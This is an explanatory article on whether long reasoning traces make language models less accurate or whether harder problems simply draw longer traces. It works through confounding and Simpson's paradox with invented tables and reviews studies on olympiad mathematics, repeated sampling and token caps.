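# Does longer reasoning make AI models less accurate, or are harder problems reasoned about for longer?

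## How problem difficulty can make long reasoning look harmful

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought in many papers. Researchers measure its length in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Some traces are a few hundred tokens long, and others are tens of thousands.

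OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, supported this approach with two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the computation used in training and with test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while it answers. Test-time compute can go into a longer trace or into many separate attempts. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts. The dispute about long reasoning concerns the longer trace. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a small model with extra time to reason can often beat a much larger one that must answer at once.

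Researchers who collect traces and sort them by length tend to find lower accuracy among the longest ones. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), a study of logic problems, reports accuracy of about 95% among the shortest outputs and under 40% among the longest. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several studies in which wrong answers had longer traces than right ones, or in which accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell.

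Accuracy can rise when a model reasons for longer on the same problems, even if its longer outputs are less accurate than its shorter ones. Every point on OpenAI's chart uses the same AIME exam, but a table of outputs sorted by length has different problems in its short and long rows.

### Prediction and causation

If someone knows only the length of a finished trace, a plain correlation between length and accuracy is enough to decide whether to trust an answer less after 20,000 tokens than after 2,000. A company could use that correlation to send the answers with the longest traces to a human checker, without needing to know why long traces go wrong. How well length predicts errors varies by model, however. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that an unusually long trace was a sign of a wrong answer for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but had almost no predictive value for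 one of the Qwen3 models.

The causal question is whether the same model would do worse on the same problem if someone made it reason for longer. Anyone choosing how much reasoning to allow needs to know this, because that choice changes the length of the reasoning but not the problem. A fall in accuracy caused by giving a model more reasoning before it answers is called inverse scaling with test-time compute. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks designed to provoke it.

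A reasoning trace has its natural length when the model decides when to stop. A forced budget is an amount of reasoning set by an experimenter, who may instruct the model, change a setting, cut the trace off or make the model continue. Most reported correlations are between natural length and accuracy. They are directly relevant to predicting accuracy, but it is a mistake to treat them as advice about what budget to set.

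### Difficulty as a common cause

Problem difficulty affects both accuracy and the length of the reasoning trace. Models fail hard problems more often, and hard problems usually take more steps and more false starts. The dispute is over whether a longer trace itself raises accuracy, lowers it, or has no effect.

Hard problems lead to both longer reasoning traces and more errors, so long traces would be wrong more often even if length had no effect on accuracy. This is difficulty confounding. Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the association between them no longer measures the effect of one on the other. Before drawing any conclusion from their own raw correlations, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* that harder questions, or questions from a particular field such as algebra, may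 call for longer traces and also have lower accuracy.

As the algebra example suggests, "difficulty" here means anything about a problem that both lengthens traces and lowers accuracy. What is difficult for the model may differ from what a human grader considers difficult. OpenAI compared o1 to a person who thinks for a long time before answering a difficult question, and the same statistical problem arises with people. Students tend to pause longest on the exam questions they are most likely to get wrong, but few teachers would conclude that the pauses caused the mistakes.

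Harder problems do not always get longer traces. Hu and colleagues describe models that write disproportionately long traces for simple problems. They also cite work by Shojaee and colleagues in which traces grew with problem complexity but shrank on the most complex problems, although the models had tokens left. Where that happens, the bias reverses, because the problems a model fails most often get short traces, and long reasoning looks better than it is. The direction of the confounding therefore needs checking for each model and test, though it is reasonable to assume by default that hard problems get long traces.

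### Simpson's paradox

Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect as well as exaggerate its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. For example, a treatment can look worse overall even though it is better for every kind of patient.

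*Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) describes a real example from kidney stone treatment. Surgeons removed stones either by open surgery or through a small puncture in the skin. Open surgery succeeded more often on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but less often across all patients (78.0% against 82.6%). Its overall success rate was lower because more of its patients had stones that were hard to treat. About three quarters of patients with large or multiple stones had open surgery, while about three quarters of those with small stones had the puncture procedure.

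Models tend to reason longer about harder problems, so long reasoning may look harmful, just as open surgery can when surgeons use it more often for the harder cases.

### An example with 200 traces

This example uses invented numbers, chosen so that long traces are correct more often than short ones on both easy and hard problems. It has 100 traces from easy problems and 100 from hard ones, all at natural length. The model usually writes short traces for easy problems and long traces for hard ones.

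| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard problems | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 32 of 80 right (40%) |
| All problems | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 51 of 100 right (51%) |

Long traces are more accurate than short ones by 5 percentage points on easy problems and by 10 points on hard ones, yet they are 27 points less accurate in the bottom row.

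Long traces score lower in the bottom row because more of them come from hard problems. Each figure in that row is an average weighted by the shares of easy and hard problems. Of the short traces, 80% come from easy problems, so their score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78. Only 20% of the long traces come from easy problems, so their score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40 = 51.

If an experimenter forces every trace to be long, half the problems are still easy and half are still hard. If forced traces succeed as often as natural traces of the same length on the same type of problem, the model gets 95% of the easy half and 40% of the hard half, or 67.5% overall. Forcing every trace to be short gives 90% and 30%, or 60% overall. Left alone, the model scored 129 out of 200, or 64.5%. Longer reasoning therefore helps, raising accuracy by 7.5 points from the forced short condition to the forced long one. A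 developer who trusted the bottom row and forced every trace to be short would expect about 78% and get 60%.

In the notation of causal inference, the forced figure is the probability of a right answer given do(long), where "do" marks that someone has set the length from outside:

P(right | do(long)) = P(right | long, easy) × P(easy) + P(right | long, hard) × P(hard) = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.675

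The ordinary conditional probability, P(right | long), uses the same two success rates but weights them by the shares of easy and hard problems among the long traces, 0.2 and 0.8. Only the weights differ between observing that a trace is long and making it long. Setting the length by intervention stops difficulty from influencing it, so the long and short groups contain the same mix of problems.

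On an even mix of problems, long traces would score 67.5 instead of 51, and short traces would score 60 instead of 78. The difference in problem mix therefore lowers the long traces' score by 16.5 points and raises the short traces' score by 18, which puts long traces 34.5 points behind. Longer reasoning adds 7.5 points, leaving the 27-point deficit.

Such reversals are rare in randomly generated tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put the chance of one at no more than about 3%. But reasoning traces aren't random tables, because a model's trace lengths respond to the problem. If the four success rates above stay the same, and the same share, s, of easy traces are short and of hard traces are long, then short traces score 30 + 60s percent and long traces score 95 − 55s percent. At s = 0.5, length is unrelated to difficulty, and the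 comparison correctly gives 60% for short traces and 67.5% for long ones. Once s reaches 0.57, short traces score higher. In this example, even a mild tendency to write more on hard problems would make long reasoning look harmful, although it helps on both easy and hard problems.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the traces should be divided by difficulty, which no statistic can establish. The reason to divide them this way is that difficulty is fixed before the model writes its first token, so length cannot change it. Length could, however, change the number of mistakes in a trace. If longer reasoning does harm by giving a model more chances to make mistakes, comparing only traces with equal numbers of mistakes would hide that harm. The encyclopedia illustrates this error with contraceptive pills, which can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent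 clots by preventing pregnancy. An estimate of the pill's total effect should not adjust for pregnancy, because preventing pregnancy is one of the ways the pill affects clotting.

The example also gives every problem in a type the same chance of success. Real problems labelled "hard" vary in difficulty, and the model may write its longest traces on the hopeless ones, so difficulty would still partly confound the comparison within the hard row. The effect of length may also differ across types. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy varied with length mainly on problems the model could solve some of the time, and barely on easy or hopeless ones. The 7.5 points are an average of a 5-point and a 10-point gain, so a test with a different mix of problems would give a different average.

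### The same totals with the opposite effect

Longer reasoning could still reduce accuracy even though difficulty confounds the correlation. Here is another set of 200 traces, again divided into easy and hard and into short and long.

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 68 of 80 right (85%) | 15 of 20 right (75%) |
| Hard problems | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 36 of 80 right (45%) |
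| All problems | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 51 of 100 right (51%) |

The bottom row is identical to the earlier one, and difficulty is still a confounder because most long traces come from hard problems. But long traces now do worse on both easy and hard problems. Forcing every trace to be long gives 60% and forcing every trace to be short gives 67.5%, which reverses the earlier result. In a third version, length has no effect, and the model gets 87% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones whatever the length. Short traces again score 78% and long ones 51%, but forcing all traces to be short gives 64.5%, and so does forcing them all to be long.

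The pooled figures are consistent with longer reasoning raising accuracy by 7.5 points, lowering it by 7.5 points, or having no effect. If it lowers accuracy, difficulty accounts for 19.5 of the 27 points and longer reasoning for the other 7.5. A critic who attributed the correlation to difficulty would then be mostly right, but would be wrong to conclude that longer reasoning does no harm.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when two variables share an unmeasured common cause, the observed data are compatible with any effect of one on the other. It adds that a confounder is often misunderstood as a rival explanation for the outcome. A confounder makes the observed relationship an unreliable measure of the suspected cause's effect. Showing that hard problems draw long traces therefore removes one argument that long reasoning is harmful, but doesn't show that it is safe.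 Testing that requires comparing traces of different lengths on problems of similar difficulty, or setting the length experimentally.

### Designs that control for more

A pooled correlation, computed over traces from many problems, does not control for difficulty or any other confounder. Sorting the problems into difficulty bands removes the confounding from large differences in difficulty, but smaller differences remain within each band. A within-question comparison holds difficulty exactly equal by comparing several traces that one model wrote for the same question. It is still subject to run-level confounding, in which a run that gets stuck is both longer and more often wrong. Token caps can also distort the comparison, because a trace that reaches the maximum length may end without an answer and count as an error.

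Some researchers therefore edit failed attempts out of a trace or pair long and short traces that follow the same plan. Forced budgets give the most control over length, because the experimenter sets the amount of reasoning instead of letting it vary with the problem. However, a trace that the experimenter has lengthened or cut short may not be much like one that the model ended by itself.

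## OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini on olympiad mathematics: sorting problems by difficulty

The simplest way to control for difficulty is to sort problems by difficulty and compare long and short reasoning traces from problems of similar difficulty. In an early use of this method, *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Algaba and Ginis, 2025) tested two small OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, on the 4,428 problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems with reference answers. The study ran o3-mini at both medium and high reasoning effort.

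Every Omni-MATH problem has a difficulty rating of up to 10 and belongs to one to three fields of mathematics. Ballon and colleagues split the ratings at their quartiles into four tiers and grouped the fields into six: algebra, applied mathematics, calculus, discrete mathematics, geometry and number theory. Omni-Judge, a language model, graded the answers against the references. It agrees with GPT-4o's grading about 92% of the time, and GPT-4o agrees with human graders about 98% of the time, so some grades are wrong. Random grading mistakes would weaken the measured link between length and accuracy rather than create one. Grading mistakes could exaggerate the link only if Omni-Judge wrongly rejected a larger share of the answers that followed long traces.

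o1-mini got 40% to 60% of problems right, depending on the field. o3-mini (medium) passed 50% in every field, and o3-mini (high) gained about 4 points more on average. All three used more tokens in higher tiers and generally got fewer of those problems right. The shortest traces came mostly from the lowest tiers and the longest mostly from the highest, which is the imbalance that can produce Simpson's paradox.

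In the pooled data, accuracy fell as token counts rose, as expected. It also fell within each tier and generally within each field. In geometry, oddly, all three models spent more tokens on tier 3 than on tier 4 and got more of tier 3 right. Ballon and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the extra reasoning, although tier 3 should be easier anyway.

### The regression and its controls

To put a number on the decline, Ballon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model:

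log(P(right) / P(wrong)) = β₀ + β₁ × tokens + tier + field

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Each tier and each field has its own constant, which raises or lowers the odds for every problem in it. The coefficient β₁ therefore measures how the odds differ between longer and shorter traces from problems in the same tier and field. It is assumed to be the same for every tier and field.

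The paper converts β₁ into an average marginal effect because few people can read a change in log-odds. For a trace with a predicted chance p of being right, the slope of that chance with respect to tokens is β₁ × p × (1 − p). The average of this slope over all traces is the change in accuracy associated with one more token. All values in the table are per 1,000 tokens.

| Per 1,000 tokens | o1-mini | o3-mini (medium) | o3-mini (high) |
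|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds, no controls | −0.185 | −0.125 | −0.058 |
| Change in log-odds, with tier and field | −0.161 | −0.108 | −0.051 |
| Average marginal effect, with tier and field | −3.16 points | −1.96 points | −0.81 points |

Among o1-mini traces from problems in the same tier and field, a trace that was 1,000 tokens longer was, on average, about 3 percentage points less likely to be right. The paper describes this as the effect of additional reasoning tokens, but it is still a correlation across different problems.

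Adding tier and field shrank the coefficients by only 12% to 14%. This would mean that difficulty explains about an eighth of the association, and long reasoning the rest, only if a problem's tier and field captured everything that makes it hard for the model.

### Difficulty that remains inside a tier

A tier that holds about a quarter of the problems can still contain a wide range of difficulty, which could confound the results within that tier. Ballon and colleagues partly addressed this objection by rerunning the regression with the finer difficulty levels from 0 to 10, and they got similar results. The width of the tiers is therefore probably not the main problem.

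A larger limitation is that the ratings describe difficulty for people. A problem might be rated hard because few students know the trick it needs, but be easy for a model that has seen the trick many times in training. Another might be rated easy because it needs only tedious casework, which a model could still get wrong.

Several studies have compared human difficulty ratings with difficulty estimated from models' own answers. In *RIDE* (2025), difficulty estimated from 35 models' responses to mathematics problems had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets. The agreement looks better on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with five human-assigned levels. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports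 that median difficulty for models on this set generally rises with the human level, but the spread around the median also grows. If Omni-MATH follows the same pattern, its top tiers, which contain most of the long traces, mix problems of very unequal difficulty for the model.

Better data on how hard people find each problem still explains only part of the variation in models' accuracy. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 problems from the mathematics section of South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of examinees, and averaged accuracy on each problem over many models. With reasoning on, the human error rate explained 18% of the variation in accuracy between problems. The points that examiners assigned to each problem explained 5%, but they take only two values in this set, which limits how much they could explain.

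The slope that remains after controlling for the human difficulty rating is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that difficulty for the model linearly increases both trace length and errors, and that length has no effect on errors. Suppose also that the human rating has a correlation of r with difficulty for the model, and is related to length and errors only through that difficulty. Controlling for the rating then removes at most a fraction r² of the slope, which is about 12% for the *RIDE* figure of r = 0.34.

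The controls on Omni-MATH removed 12% to 14% of the slope. The closeness is partly luck, since the problems differ and logistic coefficients don't behave exactly like linear ones. Still, harmless reasoning and a poor measure of difficulty would together be enough to leave the slope almost intact, though harmful reasoning could also do so.

Ballon and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline but don't choose between them, and their regression cannot tell them apart. Models may reason more on problems they cannot solve, in which case difficulty, defined by the model's abilities, is a confounder. Or longer chains may themselves make a wrong solution more likely.

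The paper concludes that capping tokens is more useful for weaker reasoning models, because stronger ones still produce many right answers in long traces. The correlation between longer traces and lower accuracy is enough to justify a cap that saves money, since stopping a model early loses few right answers if it rarely succeeds after a very long trace. But stopping early doesn't help on problems the model can't solve, so a cap would raise accuracy only where the model had already found the right answer and was about to abandon it.

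### Why a flatter slope doesn't mean less harm

The marginal effects shrink from 3.16 points for o1-mini to 1.96 for o3-mini (medium) and 0.81 for o3-mini (high). A reader could conclude that long reasoning became less harmful as models improved.

The paper rejects that reading for the two o3-mini settings and attributes the flatter slope mainly to longer traces. On problems it answered correctly, o3-mini (high) had nearly the same distribution of trace lengths as o3-mini (medium), multiplied by slightly more than 2. If every trace doubled in length and every answer stayed the same, the decline in accuracy per 1,000 tokens would halve, even though the reasoning would be no more reliable.

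The published coefficients fit this account closely. The marginal effect at medium effort is 2.4 times the effect at high effort. The change in log-odds accounts for a factor of 2.1, about what the stretching alone would produce. The remaining factor of about 1.14 comes from p × (1 − p), which shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The two settings have almost the same slope when it is measured against the length of a typical trace instead of per 1,000 tokens.

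Comparing o3-mini's medium and high effort settings comes close to an experiment, because the problems and the model are the same and only OpenAI's effort setting changes. From medium to high effort, token counts more than doubled throughout and accuracy rose by about 4 points. If each additional 1,000 tokens caused o3-mini's accuracy to fall by 1.96 points, accuracy should have dropped. However, the setting may change how the model reasons as well as how long it reasons. The output limit was also 25,000 tokens for medium effort but 100,000 for high, so some medium traces may have run out of room. An average gain could also hide losses on particular problems. Still, this is the only evidence in the study in which someone other than the model changed the amount of reasoning, and the effect has the opposite sign to the regression.

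The drop from o1-mini to o3-mini (medium) needs another explanation, because their trace lengths on correctly answered problems were almost identical. Ballon and colleagues conclude that o3-mini overthinks less and uses its tokens more effectively. They may be right, but the slope also depends on how many problems the model can't solve and how much longer it reasons about them. Both can change between generations while the effect of reasoning stays the same.

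Some newer models write less when they fail on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compares failed attempts across four difficulty levels, from 0 (easiest) to 3. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on failures at level 0 and 73,900 at level 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 31,300 to 19,900. According to the paper, the simplest interpretation is that the models give up on individual lines of reasoning sooner. Other models, such as Kimi K2.6, used slightly more tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest. Giving up early would flatten a model's slope whether or not long reasoning made it less accurate.

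### Errors made without any reasoning

If human ratings are a poor measure of how hard a problem is for a model, the model's own success rate is a possible substitute. *OckBench* (2025) uses this measure and finds that, across nine OpenAI reasoning settings, token use generally rises as a problem's pass rate falls. But a pass rate from runs in which the models reasoned could be low because the reasoning went on too long, so using it to measure difficulty would assume that longer reasoning does not reduce accuracy, which is the point in question.

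A cleaner measure of difficulty is the model's accuracy when it answers without written reasoning. Researchers can compare those answers with the number of tokens the model uses on the same kind of problem when reasoning is on. If the problems that lead to long reasoning traces are also the ones the model fails without reasoning, something about the problems must have caused those failures, since the model wrote no reasoning.

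Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, compared performance with and without reasoning on three artificial tasks. The model must decide whether a string of digits has more ones than zeros, find two numbers in a list that add up with the last number to a target in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, or decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Each task comes in sizes from 5 to 101, with 500 examples per size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, its token use grew roughly in proportion to size, and accuracy stayed almost perfect at every effort level.

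Here the cause of difficulty is known because the researchers set it. Larger problems lead to longer traces, and to more errors when models answer without reasoning. Tomlinson and colleagues also proved, in a simplified mathematical model of how language models pass information along, that these tasks need reasoning tokens at least in proportion to their size, so the long traces were necessary.

On larger sizes of the counting task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with reasoning slipped to about 75%, and it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest. Pooling these traces and sorting them by length would probably show that the longer ones were wrong more often. But reasoning still raised accuracy on the problems where long traces failed most. With its reasoning budget at the minimum, Gemini scored about 50%, no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

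The Korean exam is closer to olympiad mathematics than these tasks are, and GPT-5.2 produced hardly any long wrong traces to explain on them. Park and colleagues ran models on the exam both with reasoning allowed and with an instruction to give only the final answer, and measured each problem's difficulty by the human error rate, the share of students who got it wrong. With reasoning allowed, token use rose with the human error rate (a correlation of 0.59), by about 102 tokens for each percentage point. Models therefore used about 6,000 more tokens on a problem that 80% of students got wrong than on one that 20% got wrong. In the answer-only runs, accuracy fell as the human error rate rose (a correlation of −0.52).

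Problems with longer reasoning traces thus tend to be ones that models fail more often even when told to write no working. This evidence is indirect, because token counts and answer-only accuracy were each correlated with human errors, not with each other. Some of the "answer-only" errors also followed written reasoning, since GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote an average of 1,839 tokens in its answer-only runs, compared with 13 for GPT-5.1.

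Both studies indicate that difficulty produces part of the link, but neither establishes how much of the 3.16 points for o1-mini it explains. Among 204 easier problems, Park and colleagues found three that Qwen3-VL-32B solved when it answered directly but failed in most runs when its prompt allowed reasoning. These losses are real but small compared with the gains on the full set, where allowing reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 6.5% to 54.6%.

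### Long traces on problems that need little reasoning

Difficulty may be a weaker explanation for trace length than these results suggest. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason about images and text. They cut each trace at every line break and made the model answer from what it had written so far. On problems the models could solve, the first correct answer often came before any reasoning, but the full traces continued well past that point. They conclude that length is a poor proxy for difficulty.

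If a model writes at length on problems it could answer immediately, the need for reasoning cannot explain the length. But difficulty can still confound the relationship between length and accuracy if the model writes even more on harder problems. In the same study, traces were longer on MathVision and MathVerse, two of the more challenging benchmarks, than on easier ones such as AI2D.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also found a modest relationship between difficulty and trace length. Reasoning models wrote longer traces on visual puzzles that took people longer, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30, so human response times leave most of the variation in trace length unexplained.

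### Wrong steps in solved logic puzzles

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four difficulty levels. The overall pattern resembles the one on Omni-MATH. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7% while its average output grew from about 4,200 to 19,900 tokens.

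They also report a correlation of −0.576 between a reasoning trace's length in tokens and its accuracy, but accuracy here means the share of the trace's claims that were correct. They split each trace into separate claims, such as the contents of a particular square, and checked each one by computer. The correlation comes from 85 traces on a puzzle called Tents, all of which ended in the right solution, so it does not measure how often long traces give wrong answers.

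Berdoz and colleagues attribute the correlation to harder puzzles needing more tokens and leading to more false claims. But grid size is supposed to be what makes a Tents puzzle hard, and the correlation remained when they compared only traces from grids of the same size. It was −0.32 on the smallest grids and −0.77 on the largest.

Difficulty could still be responsible, since one of the three puzzles at each size may have been harder than the others. Each size group also mixes traces from three models with different tendencies. Run-level confounding is possible too, because a run with an early false claim needs extra tokens to find and correct the mistake, while another run on the same puzzle may avoid it.

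In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran each model five times per question on eight benchmarks, including the same 4,428 Omni-MATH problems. Token use often varied widely between attempts at the same question, even when all five answers were right. Ballon and colleagues had only one answer per problem from each model, so some of the variation in length within their tiers must come from differences between runs, which better difficulty ratings would not remove.

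## Sampling the same question many times

A language model picks each token partly at random, so if it gets the same question ten times, it usually writes ten different reasoning traces. Some will be much longer than others, and on many questions only some will end in the right answer. Comparing traces from the same question controls for difficulty without having to measure it.

A standard identity shows what the comparison removes. Score each trace 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose every question has the same number of traces. Then, over all the traces together:

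Cov(length, right) = average within-question Cov(length, right) + Cov(question's mean length, question's accuracy)

The left-hand side has the same sign as the pooled correlation. A question's difficulty doesn't change from one trace to the next, so it can confound the result only through the covariance between questions. Comparing traces of the same question removes that term and leaves the covariance within questions.

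### Ten traces per question

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) examined both kinds of variation in the same data. The study used two small reasoning models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. R1-Distill was trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and R1-Preview is R1-Distill trained further with reinforcement learning. Each model answered questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), ten times per question.

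On MATH, the correlation between length and accuracy across questions was −0.68 for R1-Preview and −0.72 for R1-Distill. On GSM8K, it was −0.53 and −0.16. Difficulty contributes to these correlations. Among the MATH questions that R1-Preview got right every time, it averaged 1,691 tokens on those that R1-Distill also got right every time, and 2,833 on those that R1-Distill got wrong at least once. Since R1-Preview made no errors on either group, the difference in length must come from the questions.

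For the within-question comparison, Su and colleagues sorted each question's ten traces from shortest to longest. They then averaged the accuracy of the shortest traces, the second-shortest, and so on. Each rank has one trace from every question, so all ten ranks cover the same questions.

In three of the four combinations of model and test, accuracy rose and then fell as traces got longer. R1-Distill was most accurate at the second-shortest trace on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. R1-Preview was most accurate at the second-shortest on GSM8K and the shortest on MATH. A trace can therefore be too short, but accuracy always peaked early, and the longest traces did worse even with difficulty held equal.

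*ShorterBetter* (2025) tested the same R1-Distill model ten times on each of 150 problems from five mathematics tests. Among problems the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, traces that ended in wrong answers were on average 5,541 tokens longer than traces that ended in right answers to the same problem. Because this compares attempts at the same problem, differences in difficulty between problems cannot produce the gap.

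Each trace is a separate run, so a longer one is not a continuation of a shorter one. Su and colleagues discuss questions on which the second-longest trace was right and the longest was wrong, about 10% of questions for R1-Distill. They suggest that the added reasoning may have turned a right answer into a wrong one, but the longest trace may never have contained the right answer. The pattern can also arise by chance, since a single wrong trace among ten has a one in ten chance of being the longest even if length is unrelated to accuracy.

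### Traces that reach the token cap

Su and colleagues stopped every trace at about 8,000 tokens. Traces that reach the cap usually count as wrong, so the cap itself adds long wrong answers to the data. For example, a run that would have reached the right answer after 9,000 tokens is recorded as a wrong answer of about 8,000 tokens.

The averages suggest that many wrong traces on MATH hit the 8,000-token limit. Wrong traces averaged 6,106 tokens for R1-Preview and 6,521 for R1-Distill, compared with 2,460 and 2,907 for right ones. If the wrong traces that finished were as long on average as the right ones, roughly two thirds of all wrong traces would have hit the limit. Even if the finished ones averaged 5,000 tokens, the share would be more than a third for R1-Preview and about half for R1-Distill.

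This probably inflates the correlations of −0.68 and −0.72, since more traces hit the cap on hard questions. It may also lower accuracy among the longest traces for a given question, and Su and colleagues name the token limit as a possible cause. The weakest correlation in the study, −0.16, comes from R1-Distill on GSM8K, where even wrong traces averaged only 842 tokens. GSM8K questions are also more alike in difficulty, so the cap may not be the only reason for the weak correlation.

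A training experiment in *To Think or Not to Think* gives a clearer view of what a cap can do. The researchers rewarded Qwen3 models for writing more, with a limit of 6,144 tokens per response. Traces grew towards the limit, and the share that reached a readable answer fell to about 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Among the traces that did reach an answer, accuracy hardly changed. Anyone who counted the unfinished traces as errors would have seen accuracy collapse as length rose, although the answers the model actually gave were about as good as before. (The traces that still finished may have come from easier questions, which would flatter that comparison.)

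### The shortest and longest of 20 traces

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, avoided most of this problem by allowing up to 32,768 tokens and excluding traces whose reasoning was still unfinished at that point. None of the remaining traces failed because its reasoning was cut off, but the comparison omits runs that would have succeeded with more tokens, such as one that needed 35,000.

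They tested four larger open models on three mathematics competitions of 30 problems each, sampling 20 traces per question. For each question they compared the shortest trace, the longest, and one picked at random. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three competitions, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets.

| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
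| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| R1-670B | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

For LN-Super-49B, Nvidia's reasoning version of a Llama model, the shortest trace was right more than twice as often as the longest. For the other three models, the longest trace was 12 to 19 points less accurate than a random one, while the shortest was only about 2 to 5 points more accurate.

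Hassid and colleagues also tested the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, which makes 16 combinations of model and test. The longest trace was less accurate than a randomly chosen one in all 16, and the shortest was more accurate in 12.

Some of the smaller gains could be noise. The shortest-trace figure for mathematics is based on one answer to each of 90 problems, so QwQ-32B's gain of 2.2 points is a difference of two correct answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, repeated mathematics tests with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for the same model. Scores varied most on tests of 30 or 40 problems. The 34.5-point gap for LN-Super-49B is far too large to dismiss as noise, and the longest traces fail too consistently to be dismissed that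 way.

Hassid and colleagues also sorted the questions into thirds by each model's own success rate. LN-Super-49B averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics problems and 16,600 on the hardest, a factor of 2.9. Its right answers on the hardest third were longer (12,400 tokens) than its wrong answers on the easiest third (11,100). No single length separates right answers from wrong ones, so a developer who capped every trace at 12,000 tokens would cut off many that would have reached the right answer on hard problems.

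When the mathematics problems were split into thirds by difficulty, correct traces were shorter on average than wrong ones in every third where the model made any errors. On GPQA-Diamond, this was true of the middle third but not the hardest. In the hardest third, LN-Super-49B averaged 7,100 tokens for correct traces and 6,900 for wrong ones, R1-32B averaged 8,300 and 7,800, and QwQ-32B averaged 11,100 and 10,600. R1-670B averaged 17,900 for both.

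Lucky guesses may explain part of this, because a guess on a multiple-choice test can be right after a trace of any length. It is still notable that right traces weren't shorter on the hardest science questions, because each third mixes questions of somewhat different difficulty. The right answers in each third come mostly from its easier questions, which tends to make right traces look shorter.

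### Accuracy curves for single problems

With enough traces, researchers can plot accuracy against length for each problem separately. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 traces from DeepSeek-R1 for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and divided each problem's traces into five bins by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then fell. The same shape appeared when they rescaled each problem's lengths to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the curves.

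They call the peak a "sweet spot" and conclude that each problem has its own best range of lengths. A single problem's curve is weak evidence for this, since 50 traces in five bins average only ten per bin. The averaged curve is more reliable, but any trace that reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer would count as an error in one of the longest bins.

The results were clearer for multiplication, because the number of digits sets the difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded on numbers of up to six digits, however long the trace was, and almost always failed on numbers of more than twelve. Between seven and eleven digits, accuracy rose with trace length and then fell considerably. Marjanović and colleagues later found the same rise and fall on AIME problems in two newer models, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss-120b result is a useful check because that model's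 traces are much more concise than DeepSeek-R1's and lack the repeated re-checking that people often blame for overthinking.

*To Think or Not to Think* also found that accuracy peaks at a certain length, and that length matters mainly on questions a model solves only some of the time. The study sampled 64 traces per question from three Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500 and compared each trace's length with the average for correct traces on the same question. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that average and fell for shorter and longer traces.

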